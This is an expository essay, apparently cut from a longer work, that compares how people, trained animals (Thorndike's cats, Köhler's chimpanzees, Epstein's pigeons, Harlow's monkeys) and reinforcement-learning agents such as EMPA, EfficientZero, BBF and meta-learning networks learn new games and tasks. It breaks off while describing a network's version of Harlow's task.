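Most people expect a key to open a door, even in a game they have never seen. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps players by changing a game so that they could no longer rely on it. They built a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They changed how things looked or responded, but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

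| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 | – |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | – |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
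| As above for empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects are blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. Many said they could finish only by memorising the level.

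To test whether a confusing picture would slow down any learner, whatever it knows, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller version of the game to a reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity. The program needed about 4 million actions to solve it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces would support the player made no significant difference. The program slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its network applies the same filters to every part of the screen, which builds in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

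The same changes therefore slowed people greatly but barely affected a learner without the relevant priors. This is good evidence that people's speed depends on what they already know about objects and their uses. The most general knowledge is also the most valuable. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they could see the objects but not identify them. This may explain why blurring the animals in Frostbite didn't slow players down, since they could still see that something was there. Knowing that a shape is a bird also doesn't help much in a game where birds push the player around.

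Priors about objects don't explain the whole gap. In the smaller game, people made roughly 3,000 key presses a minute, which would come to about 60,000 in 20 minutes. The program needed over 60 times as many on an easier level. People playing the last version still knew about gravity, arrow keys and games in general, and they may also remember more from each attempt.

Priors can also make people play worse. In another game, Dubey and colleagues put a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

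### Working out the rules as a program

If people learn quickly because they know about objects, a program with similar knowledge should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built one called EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent. It plays in a repeating cycle:

1. *Observe.* EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their types and positions. It doesn't have to find them in the pixels.
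2. *Model.* It describes the game as a small program with three parts: how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game. One rule might be that a box moves when the player pushes it, and another that the player wins when no blue objects are left. EMPA considers many possible descriptions and prefers those that best predict what it has seen.
3. *Explore.* It looks for pairs of types that it has never seen touch, and makes bringing them together a goal. This can mean planning a long trip to find out what a key does to a door.
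4. *Plan.* It uses the most probable description as a simulator and searches through imagined sequences of actions. An imagined situation scores well if it wins the game, completes a step towards winning, or brings the player closer to such a step. Reaching an informative contact counts in the same way.
5. *Act and revise.* It carries out the plan and changes the description when something unexpected happens. If an orange object kills the player, EMPA avoids orange objects from then on wherever it can.

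In the second step, EMPA weighs each description θ by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(θ)

It starts by giving every description the same probability, p(θ). A game with ten types of object has over 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions, but each collision is evidence against a great many of them. If a box moves when the player touches it, every description in which the box blocks the player becomes far less probable.

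The scores in the fourth step are heuristics that EMPA derives from rules it has only just inferred, so EMPA contains something close to a heuristics generator. Unlike the planner FF, EMPA gets its description of the environment by experiment. These experiments are attempts in the game, but EMPA doesn't need to repeat a successful action many times to learn from it.

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game and 300 people in all. Everything appeared as plain coloured blocks, and the colours varied from person to person, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured learning efficiency as

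κ = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person, which gives a κ of at least 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Double DQN, an improved DQN, won two levels in 250,000 steps and no more by one million steps. Even if we count only the first 250,000 steps, its κ is 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, over 1,500 times lower than EMPA's.

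EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, did no better on average. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, at which point both deep learning programs were still exploring at random. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times, but Double DQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

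When the researchers replaced EMPA's exploration with mostly random actions, it failed badly in games that need a long sequence of steps before any reward. Removing parts of the planner also caused failures. To learn these games quickly, a learner therefore needs an accurate model and also has to know what to test and how to search.

EMPA has a very large advantage because it describes games in a subset of the language they are written in, so the true rules are nearly always among its options. It also assumes that the same contact always has the same effect. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might not work as well in environments that don't match these assumptions. The result shows how much the right priors can reduce the experience a learner needs, but EMPA's designers supplied those priors.

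*Language and Experience* (2025) separates learning a game's rules from using them. It gave people and a program that infers rules ten lives in each of ten new games. The median person solved nine games and the program solved all ten, while Double DQN didn't win a single level. An agent that knew the true rules from the start solved most of the games in its first life. Ruthenis thinks a general planner should behave this way, at least in simple games. People and ordinary agents seem to use most of their attempts to learn the rules.

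### Agents that learn in two hours

DQN was an early design, and later agents need far less play. Researchers compare them on a benchmark called Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. This is just under two hours of play, about the same as the tester's practice. The usual measure is the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)

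Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that EfficientZero was the first agent to average more than 100% with this little play. Its mean score was 194% and its median 109%, and it beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games.

EfficientZero learns a world model and searches through it before each action. It improves on an earlier agent, MuZero, in three ways. First, it learns to predict its own internal summary of the next screen. The summary contains at least hundreds of numbers, so each step gives the model much more to learn from than a single reward would. Second, it predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of exactly when each point will come. In Pong, for example, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to say on which frame the point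 will be lost. Third, it uses its current model to re-evaluate old experience, because an action that led nowhere when the agent played badly might be good now. Removing the first change lowered the mean score from 194% to 88%, and removing either of the other two alone lowered it to just under 150%.

Another agent, BBF, reaches a similar level without searching through a world model. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, gave it a much larger network and had it learn more from each action. The original DQN updated its network once every four actions, whereas BBF makes eight updates per action, mostly by reusing stored experience. This repetition can make a network fit its early experience too closely, so BBF periodically resets its network in part and relearns from memory. It also learns to predict its own future internal states, much as EfficientZero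 does. Its average over the middle half of all runs was above the tester's level.

These agents are counterexamples to the claim that learning by trial and error needs hundreds of hours of play. They have no built-in knowledge of keys, ladders or monsters, and each starts every game from scratch. They need fewer real attempts because they do more with each one. EfficientZero makes simulated attempts, and BBF replays old ones hundreds of thousands of times.

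The averages also hide large differences between games. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 and the tester 30.5, a normalised score of over 1,400%. Without that game, the mean would be about 145%. In Frostbite, EfficientZero scored 296 after two hours. This is 5% on the normalised scale and less than the 356 that Tsividis and colleagues' newcomers averaged in their first game. An earlier agent, SPR, scored 1,822 in Frostbite after two hours, about what people scored in their first game after reading the manual.

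The newcomers to Frostbite reached the tester's level in about 15 minutes, so an agent that matches the tester after two hours has still learned more slowly than they did. People can also score much higher than the tester. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even agents with average scores above 10,000% of the two-hour human level remain far behind human world records.

Progress on this benchmark has continued, but unevenly. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, a successor from 2024, as the best agent. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157% for an agent that learns from a world model, but a median of only 71%, so the agent scored below the tester in a typical game. Two hours of play is still far too little for agents to match the tester in some games. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning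 at Scale* (2026), a version of BBF that uses several networks scored 1,205 in Alien, where the tester scored 7,128, and *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a similar score of 1,183 for a different agent.

The agents' skills may also be narrow. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on simplified versions of the games they had learned. The agents' scores dropped sharply, unlike people's, which suggests that the agents relied on shortcuts specific to the original versions.

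### Suites of unfamiliar games

An Atari score measures how well an agent plays after training, but not how the agent came to understand the game. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that researchers should measure this process directly. They propose suites of games whose rules, objects or goals are hidden at first or change during play, so an agent must build a new world model from little interaction.

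Ying and colleagues propose that people do this using models at two levels. A model of one environment, such as a mental map of New York, depends on abstract models that apply in many places, such as an understanding of physics. The abstract models act as priors, so a few observations can be enough to build the specific one. On this view, a person who has mastered one platform game can learn the next one faster even if its characters and levels are new. Ying and colleagues report no new experiment, but several later studies have compared learners on less familiar games.

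In *Reason to Play* (2026), people took a median of 46 to 124 steps to win for the first time, depending on the game. Reinforcement learners that won at all typically needed 10 to 100 times as many steps, and Double DQN's median in one game was 23,940. *PlayTrain* (2026) tested people and two standard learning methods on eight games that a language model had generated. At least one method reached the human average in six of the games, but this took a million steps in one game and 81 million in another. Unlike BBF, these methods aren't designed to learn from little experience, so the results are weak evidence of the best that trial and error can do.

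*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that is designed for this purpose. It starts with the assumption that the screen contains objects that interact, learns from raw pixels without a neural network, and allows itself only 10,000 steps per game. It learned faster than the deep reinforcement learners it competed with, though only in simple games. Unlike EMPA, it has to find the objects for itself, so the advantage of object priors doesn't depend on someone listing the objects in advance. (Language-model agents have had mixed results on such suites: the best in *Reason to Play* needed about as many steps as people, but those in *AI GameStore* (2026) scored under 10% of the human median.)

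### Whether a person starts from zero

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that people and DQN aren't doing the same task, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of related problems, while DQN starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agree, and reply that this is their point. They argue that people never start from scratch, so anyone who wants machines to learn like people has to explain what people start with.

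The size of that head start depends on how one counts. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, more than the roughly 45,000 hours that DQN trained across all 49 games. But the person spent those hours learning many things, such as how to cook, read and cross the road, while DQN's 924 hours of Frostbite went into learning that one game. Counting all of the person's earlier experience as practice for a single game would be as misleading as counting none of it.

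Whether to count a person's experience before the game depends on the question. Counting from the start of play is fair for predicting how much practice a learner will need in the next new game. By that count, people are far ahead of DQN and still ahead of the two-hour agents in games such as Frostbite. But an explanation of where people's heuristics came from has to include their earlier experience, since a player who runs for the key may be repeating what worked in other games.

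Dubey and colleagues' experiment removes some of the benefit of that earlier life without measuring it. They also point out that the most important priors appear early. Infants seem to treat objects as connected wholes by two months and to group similar things at three to five months, but they don't recognise particular objects quickly until about 18 to 24 months. Roughly, the earlier a kind of knowledge appears, the more it hurt players when that knowledge became useless. Even so, a prior present at two months could come from evolution, from two months of looking around, or from both.

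BBF's two hours of play also leave out the years that researchers spent trying out designs on the same 26 games. Schwarzer and colleagues checked whether this had given BBF an unfair advantage by testing it on 29 other Atari games. Those games were harder for BBF, but also for DQN, and BBF's design choices helped at least as much there as on the original 26. So the design works beyond the games it was developed on, although people found it largely by trial and error. EMPA's designers likewise supplied its priors, which they took from decades of research on children and adults.

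A fairer comparison would give both learners a known history before the new game, for example by training the agent on many other games. Researchers can control much of what a laboratory animal or a neural network experiences, but they can't remove parts of a person's childhood to see which priors remain.

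## Cats, apes and monkeys: gradual learning, insight and learning to learn

In 1898 Edward Thorndike complained that most beliefs about clever animals came from stories about pets whose earlier experiences were unknown. He added that the stories were selective, because people reported the dog that found its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers but not the many dogs that got lost. He therefore set tasks for animals that had never met anything similar, and later reprinted this work in *Animal Intelligence* (1911).

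### Cats in puzzle boxes

Thorndike put a hungry cat in a wooden box, usually about 20 inches long and 12 high, and left food outside where the cat could see it. To open box A, the cat had to claw at a wire loop hanging inside the front. In other boxes it had to turn a button, press a lever or pull a string. Thorndike timed each escape and kept putting the cat back in the box until it got out almost at once.

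A cat in its first box tried to squeeze through the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at everything in reach, often for eight or ten minutes without rest. Eventually it caught the loop by accident. The table summarises the times, in seconds, Thorndike recorded for cat 12 over 24 trials in box A.

| Trials | Average | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 64 | 15 | 160 |
| 7 to 12 | 20 | 11 | 30 |
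| 13 to 18 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| 19 to 24 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

The cat improved, but with setbacks. The third trial, for example, took three times as long as the second. Thorndike thought the pleasure of escaping "stamps in" the movement that led to it, an idea he later stated as the law of effect.

Thorndike also used escape times to argue that his animals didn't reason. If a cat came to understand how a box opened, it should open the box promptly from then on, and its times should show "a sudden vertical descent". He found no such drop for any box that required a complicated act. Five of the eight cats escaped from box G, where they had to press down a thumb latch and push the door. Three of those five learned to go straight for the latch. The other two escaped several times, then failed, and eventually stopped trying, which is hard to explain if they had worked out what the latch did.

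Thorndike couldn't tell cats how to escape from a box, so he tried the nearest equivalents. Cats that had failed to escape didn't learn how by watching another cat do it, or by having someone take their paw and press the latch with it.

His test was biased against finding reasoning, however. He accepted that one success could be enough for a cat to learn an act if the act was simple and the cat was attending to it. Cats came close to this in two boxes, one with a lever and one with a string just outside the bars, but he put these cases down to an easy association. Cats are most likely to understand simple mechanisms, so he was discounting the most likely evidence of understanding.

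The cats also often had too little information for good reasoning to help them much, like the hospital visitor in a building with no floor plan. In one version of the loop box, the string ran outside, where they couldn't see it. Box Z had no mechanism, and Thorndike opened it whenever the cat licked itself (or, for some cats, scratched). The cats learned this too, but even a perfect heuristics generator could have discovered it only by trying things.

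Box Z also produced a result that Thorndike couldn't explain. A cat that pressed a latch without getting out would press it again immediately, but a cat that licked itself without getting out didn't immediately lick itself again. The cats may have had some sense that latches are connected to doors and licking isn't.

### Whether learning is really gradual

In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that the gradual learning curve is largely a product of averaging across animals. They found that individual animals often went from a beginner's level to nearly their final level within one to ten trials. Suppose ten rats each switch from never responding to always responding in a single trial, but one switches on trial 11, another on trial 12, and so on up to trial 20. The average rises by ten percentage points per trial, although no rat improved gradually.

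The worry that a group's smooth learning curve may not match any individual's is an old one. According to the review *Slow or sudden*, Krechevsky was already insisting in the 1930s that psychologists study each animal individually. Psychologists at the time were debating whether an animal that hasn't yet solved a problem is learning by trial and error or testing hypotheses, which is close to the dispute between the two accounts of general intelligence. *Revisiting Hebb* raises the same worry about people who learn a list through repetition.

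Averaging can't explain the slopes Thorndike found, because he drew a separate curve for each cat. But cat 12's times fit either view. After the fourth trial it never took longer than 30 seconds, so it may have found the solution by then and spent the next twenty trials getting quicker.

A sudden change in behaviour doesn't prove sudden learning either. Take the update rule V ← V + α(r − V), with V starting at 0, α = 0.1 and r = 1 for each reward, and suppose that a rat responds only when V is above 0.5. After six rewards V is 0.47, and after the seventh it is 0.52. An observer would see no response for seven trials and then an abrupt start, although V had risen with every reward.

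Harris tested this kind of explanation on rats that were learning to approach a food dispenser. Individual rats often began responding late, but their response rate then rose relatively gradually. A model of gradual learning with a threshold fitted each rat's data as well as the type of curve Gallistel and colleagues had suggested. Both accounts of general intelligence can therefore produce either shape of curve, so the shape is less informative than what the animal could see and what it had done before.

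### Chimpanzees with boxes and sticks

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave animals problems in which everything they needed was in view. He was working at a primate station on Tenerife when the outbreak of the First World War stranded him there. According to Gould and Gould in *The Animal Mind*, he kept nine chimpanzees of various ages in a large outdoor pen.

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, retell one of Köhler's experiments. He put a banana out of reach in a corner of a room and left a small wooden crate about 2.5 metres from the spot beneath it. Six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and missed. One of them then paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of that spot, jumped from it and tore the banana down.

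In another experiment, a chimpanzee called Sultan fitted two bamboo sticks together to reach bananas outside his cage. Köhler had given him a hint by putting a finger into the end of one of the sticks. Köhler's 1917 book, published in English as *The Mentality of Apes*, has plates of Sultan making a double stick and of another chimpanzee, Grande, with a four-storey structure.

Köhler called such solutions insight. They came suddenly, often after a pause, and the animal carried them out in one smooth sequence. He argued that solving a problem doesn't have to involve trial and error. The chimpanzee with the crate had tried jumping from the floor, which showed that this wouldn't work, but it didn't push the crate in several wrong directions before pushing it the right way.

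The pause is harder to interpret. The chimpanzee may have been analysing the situation, or imagining moving the crate to various places, which would count as simulated attempts. Or it may simply have stopped jumping, noticed the crate and done something it had often done before.

The last possibility is serious, because the pen contained boxes, poles and sticks that the chimpanzees could experiment with whenever they liked. In 1945, the psychologist H. G. Birch examined how chimpanzees' earlier play with sticks affects their ability to solve such problems. Epstein and colleagues cite his work as evidence that chimpanzees can't solve these problems without certain earlier experiences.

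### Pigeons that had practised the parts

Epstein and colleagues thought that to solve the crate problem, a chimpanzee needed to be able to push objects towards targets and climb on an object to reach something else. Pigeons don't normally do either, so the researchers could decide exactly which relevant experiences each bird had.

The researchers taught some pigeons to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot on the wall of the chamber. In separate sessions with the box fixed in place, the birds learned to climb onto it and peck a toy banana hanging above. The researchers also left the birds alone with the banana out of reach until they stopped flying or jumping at it. No bird was ever rewarded for pushing the box towards the banana.

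For the test, they hung the banana 41 centimetres above the floor, put the box somewhere else and removed the green spot. Eleven pigeons with different training took part.

| Training before the test | Pigeons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards a target, climb and peck, stop jumping at the banana | 4 | All succeeded |
| The same, but without learning to stop jumping | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana, then succeeded after about 7 minutes |
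| Climb and peck, push without a target | 2 | Pushed the box around aimlessly; one happened to succeed after more than 14 minutes |
| Climb and peck, never push | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Peck the banana, never climb | 2 | Failed even with the box already under the banana |

Three of the four fully trained birds solved the problem in under two minutes, according to Cook and Fowler (2014), who later studied the same task. The fourth took 24 minutes, but it succeeded within four minutes after the researchers dimmed some very bright filming lights.

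The successful birds behaved much like Köhler's chimpanzee. At first they stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then they suddenly began to push the box, looking at the banana as they went and correcting their direction. They stopped in the right place and climbed up. People who watched the recordings credited the birds with all kinds of human thoughts and feelings.

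Epstein and colleagues explain the sequence without mentioning insight. The birds looked perplexed because the banana and the box prompted different actions. They soon stopped trying to reach the banana because they had learned that this was useless when it was too high. That left them facing the box, which they had learned to push. Once the box was under the banana, the birds saw the arrangement in which they had learned to climb and peck, so they did.

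This explanation is weakest on why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, which the researchers admit is unclear. One clue comes from birds that had learned to push towards the spot but not to peck the banana. They didn't push towards the banana in the test until they had learned to peck it. The reward for pecking had apparently made the banana a target for pushing too.

This experiment shows that a sudden, smooth solution after a pause isn't enough to establish that an animal understands a problem. It doesn't show that chimpanzees solve the problem in the same way as pigeons, or that trial and error fully explains the pigeons' success. The birds learned the individual skills by trial and error, but all five that had learned both to push the box towards a target and to climb combined these skills in a new way, without being rewarded for any attempt at the whole task. In *The Spontaneous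 Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) tested a single bird that had also learned to open a door. When he put the box behind the door and the banana out of reach, the bird quickly combined all four skills.

A planner could combine skills like this, but so could a series of habits in which each action creates the situation that triggers the next. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the animal chooses an action because it will achieve its goal. Cook and Fowler looked for this understanding in pigeons and concluded that it was absent. Their result fits Ruthenis's claim that animals lack a general planner, although apes may differ from pigeons.

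Defenders of animal insight also point to birds of the crow family. Bird and Emery reported in 2009 that captive rooks, which aren't known to use tools in the wild, bent straight wire into hooks to pull up a small bucket of food. They also dropped stones into a tube of water to bring a floating worm within reach. Their success is harder to explain by practice than that of Köhler's chimpanzees, because a bird is less likely to have played with hooks or raised a water level than an ape is to have climbed on a box. Critics such as Heyes and Shettleworth reply that much of the research on animal insight hasn't ruled out ordinary associative learning. For example, when a stone brings the worm a little closer, that rewards the bird and encourages it to drop another.

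The dispute partly depends on what counts as relevant earlier experience. Epstein's pigeons needed training in pushing towards a target, and training in pushing without one wasn't enough.

### Monkeys and 344 pairs of objects

Harry Harlow's monkeys at the University of Wisconsin had a long history of practice, and he recorded all of it. He gave them a series of problems of the same form. A monkey saw two objects, each covering a small well, and could move one of them. The food was always under the same object, whether that object was on the left or the right. After a number of trials, Harlow replaced both objects with a new pair. *Learning to learn* (2019) explains that the apparatus served mainly to stop the experimenter from accidentally giving the monkeys clues.

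The monkey had to guess on the first choice in each problem, because nothing about a new object showed whether it was the right one. The result of that guess revealed the right object, since food meant the chosen object was right and an empty well meant the other one was. The accuracy of the second choice therefore measures how well a monkey learns from a single attempt.

*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) summarises Harlow's 1949 results. In the first 8 problems, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time and improved slowly over later trials. In the last 112 of the 344 problems, they chose correctly on the second trial over 90% of the time, so they did nearly all their learning on the first trial.

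Harlow called this the formation of a "learning set", which he defined as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*). Thorndike had noticed something similar in his cats, which paid more attention to what they were doing after they had escaped from several boxes. He thought one could properly call this a change in their degree of intelligence, but he had too few cats to measure it well.

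Harlow's monkeys went through so much trial and error that their learning eventually stopped looking like trial and error. Even if each problem had lasted only six trials, a common length in later experiments, the monkeys would have made over 2,000 choices in total. Someone who saw only the last problems could easily have concluded that monkeys work out the answer by reasoning.

### The second choice in numbers

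The update rule shows how large the change was. A learner gives each object a value V, starting at 0, and after each choice it updates the value of the object it chose. It picks between the objects using the *softmax* rule, which turns the difference between their values into a probability:

P(right object) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_right − V_wrong)))

The number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the learner prefers the more valuable object. If β is 5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the first choice brings food (a reward of 1), the value of the chosen object rises from 0 to 0.1. The probability of choosing it again is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. If the first choice brings nothing, both objects are still worth 0, so the learner has a 50% chance of choosing the right one next time. With these settings, the learner needs six rewarded choices of the right object before the probability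 of choosing it passes 90%.

*Win-stay, lose-shift* is a much simpler rule: choose the same object again if it had food, and otherwise switch to the other. A learner that follows it is always right on the second trial of Harlow's problems.

The two rules are more closely related than they look. The table shows how the update rule performs with other settings. (The last column assumes that half of all first choices are right.)

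| Learner | Right after a reward | Right after no reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1, values start at 0 | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| Learning rate 1, values start at 0 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| Learning rate 0.1, values start at 0.5 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Learning rate 1, values start at 0.5 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Learning faster isn't enough, because a learner that expects nothing from either object can't be disappointed by an empty well. It also has to expect food from an untried object about half the time. An empty well then lowers the value of the chosen object below that of the other, and the learner switches. With both changes, the basic rule of trial-and-error learning behaves almost like win-stay, lose-shift. (It comes close to the monkeys' final accuracy, but this means little because the choice of β = 5 was arbitrary.)

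The monkeys may therefore have kept the same way of learning and only adjusted its settings to suit Harlow's problems. The adjusted settings are suited to situations where one attempt is enough to reveal the right answer, as it was in his laboratory.

### What the monkeys had learned

The monkeys didn't follow either rule exactly. Medin reports that early in training, monkeys usually do better on a problem if their first choice was rewarded, but after long training they usually do better if it wasn't. The later pattern is hard to explain by the simplest form of the law of effect, under which a reward should make the monkey more likely to choose the same object again.

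Part of the explanation may be curiosity. Harlow found that his monkeys' errors weren't random but came from a few habits:

- returning to an object they liked, even though it was wrong;
- confusing the right object with the side it had been on;
- preferring the left or the right well;
- leaving an object that had just brought food in order to try the other one.

The monkeys therefore got better at learning partly by losing habits that didn't suit the problems. The last habit would hurt a monkey after a correct first choice but help it after a wrong one, which could explain some of the difference that Medin describes.

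Small details of the procedure could also affect what the monkeys learned. In an unpublished experiment by Schrier and Harlow, the first trial showed only one object, placed over a central well that was otherwise used only to get the monkeys used to moving objects for food. When there was food under this object, the monkeys seemed to learn almost nothing from the trial. They may have learned to ignore a single object with food under it because it had never provided useful information.

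Monkeys can learn how to handle new problems and also remember old ones. Harlow believed that his monkeys hadn't stored hundreds of separate answers, and doubted that they would do much better than chance on old problems. But monkeys in a later experiment remembered 72 pairs of objects with about 90% accuracy after 30 to 210 days.

Researchers also disagree about whether the monkeys had learned an abstract rule. On one theory, reward strengthens whole strategies, such as win-stay, lose-shift, just as it strengthens single actions in Thorndike's account. Medin prefers a simpler explanation. Roughly, a monkey that has found food under an object expects food when it sees that object again. This expectation is similar in every problem, so the monkey can learn to choose whichever object produces it. If he is right, the monkeys could learn to learn without complex abstraction.

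Species differences are uncertain evidence on this question. In 1965, Kay and Oldfield-Box trained rats on 78 problems with solid objects, and the rats reached only about 75% accuracy, which made monkeys look much more intelligent. But rats do far better on problems that use smells, so the 1965 test may have measured their eyesight as much as their ability to learn.

Transfer to new problems is stronger evidence of an abstract rule when the animal has trained on only a few objects. Schusterman gave chimpanzees a single pair of objects and repeatedly swapped which one was right. When he moved them to new pairs, they did well on the second trial from the very first pairs, as if they had learned win-stay, lose-shift for any objects. Monkeys seem to need more variety. In one of Riopelle's experiments, 2,000 trials with only six problems gave monkeys no advantage on new ones.

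In another, Riopelle used only four objects but paired them in every combination, so an object could be right in one problem and wrong in the next. These monkeys immediately did very well on new objects. Remembering which object had been right in earlier problems didn't help, so they had to rely on the latest result. But Riopelle and Moon later found that making remembered answers useless wasn't enough. Monkeys that met mostly the same objects repeatedly, with the right one chosen at random each time, did worse on new problems than monkeys that had seen new objects in every problem. Variety also matters for machines, and researchers have since trained a neural network on a version of Harlow's task.

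## Neural networks trained to learn new tasks quickly

The network given Harlow's task was part of an experiment in *meta-learning*, which means training on many tasks so that the learner learns new ones faster. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained it and several smaller networks by reward alone. Their experiments are ten years old and tiny by current standards, but they clearly show how slow trial and error can produce a fast learner.

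### One network with two ways of learning

A neural network's *weights* are the strengths of the connections between its units, and training normally works by adjusting them. The Atari agent DQN, for instance, uses each reward only for that purpose. Wang and colleagues chose a *recurrent* network, whose activity at one step feeds into the next and so works as a short-term memory. They also gave it two extra inputs: the action it had just taken and the reward that followed. The memory therefore changes at every step:

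s_t = f_θ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the memory, a for the action and r for the reward. The network turns s_t into a probability for each possible action. (If there is something to look at, the current image goes in too.)

The slow training across tasks is the *outer loop*. Each episode begins with a blank memory and a new task m from some family of tasks D, and lasts T steps. Training looks for the weights that maximise

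J(θ) = E_{m∼D}[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where E is the average over the tasks in the family and over the luck within each one. It gets there in small steps, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ). The term ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise J fastest, which the training program estimates from the network's own attempts, and α is again a learning rate.

J counts every reward in the episode, including the early ones, when the network doesn't yet have the information to identify its task. Weights that score well make the network gather the information it needs and then use it. After training, the researchers freeze θ, so anything the network learns about a new task has to be stored in its memory. This fast adaptation within one task is the *inner loop*.

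### A few pulls of a two-armed bandit

In a two-armed bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms that pay out with unknown probabilities. In one family of these tasks that Wang and colleagues used, one arm pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the better arm is picked at random for each episode.

Bayes' rule gives the conclusions a perfect learner would draw. A reward from the left arm is three times as likely if left is the better arm (0.75 ÷ 0.25), so it multiplies the odds that left is better by three. A failure of the right arm does the same, while a failure of the left arm or a reward from the right divides the odds by three. The table's fourth column follows one such learner. The last column is for a learner that expects the arms to be unrelated and every payout rate to be equally likely.

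| Pull | Arm | Reward | Paired arms: chance that left is better | Unrelated arms: estimated payout rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 75% | 67% / 50% |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 50% | 50% / 50% |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 75% | 50% / 33% |
| 4 | Left | 1 | 90% | 60% / 33% |
| 5 | Left | 1 | 96% | 67% / 33% |

The same five results support different conclusions because the two learners have different priors. After the first pull, the learner that knows the arms come in pairs has also learned something about the right arm, which it hasn't tried.

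Before the second pull, the network receives "left, 1" as input, its memory changes, and it becomes more likely to choose left. Before the third, it receives "left, 0" and becomes less likely to choose left. Although nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network, *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, a review, describes a formal connection with Bayesian inference, in which training across tasks gives the network a prior over tasks. Networks trained on paired arms did about as well on them as the Gittins index, a strong method from statistics.

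In the outer loop, Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 bandits with unrelated arms, using 100 pulls on each, or two million pulls in total. With its weights then frozen, the network lost less reward on new bandits than two standard algorithms did, but more than the Gittins index. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would have done worse. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the reward from its inputs.

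A bandit with eleven arms shows that the outer loop can also produce a good way of exploring. In each episode of five pulls, nine arms always pay 1 and one arm, whose position changes from episode to episode, pays 5. The eleventh arm pays at most 1, but its payout reveals where the best arm is. For example, 0.2 means arm 2. A player who ignores the eleventh arm and tries the others until one pays 5 will earn 11 on average. A player who pulls the eleventh arm first and then the best arm will earn 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average.

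The network learned to pull the informative eleventh arm first and then go straight to the best one. This is a heuristic for the whole family of bandits. The network acquired it by trial and error, but someone who watched only a new episode would see it give up an immediate reward for information and then make no mistakes.

### Harlow's task on a simulated screen

For Harlow's task, the network received images of a simulated screen and could turn its view left or right. It first had to center its view on a cross in the middle. Two photographs then appeared, and it chose one by turning to it. One photograph always brought a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, whichever side they were on. The pair stayed the same for up to ten choices, and then a new episode began with new photographs.

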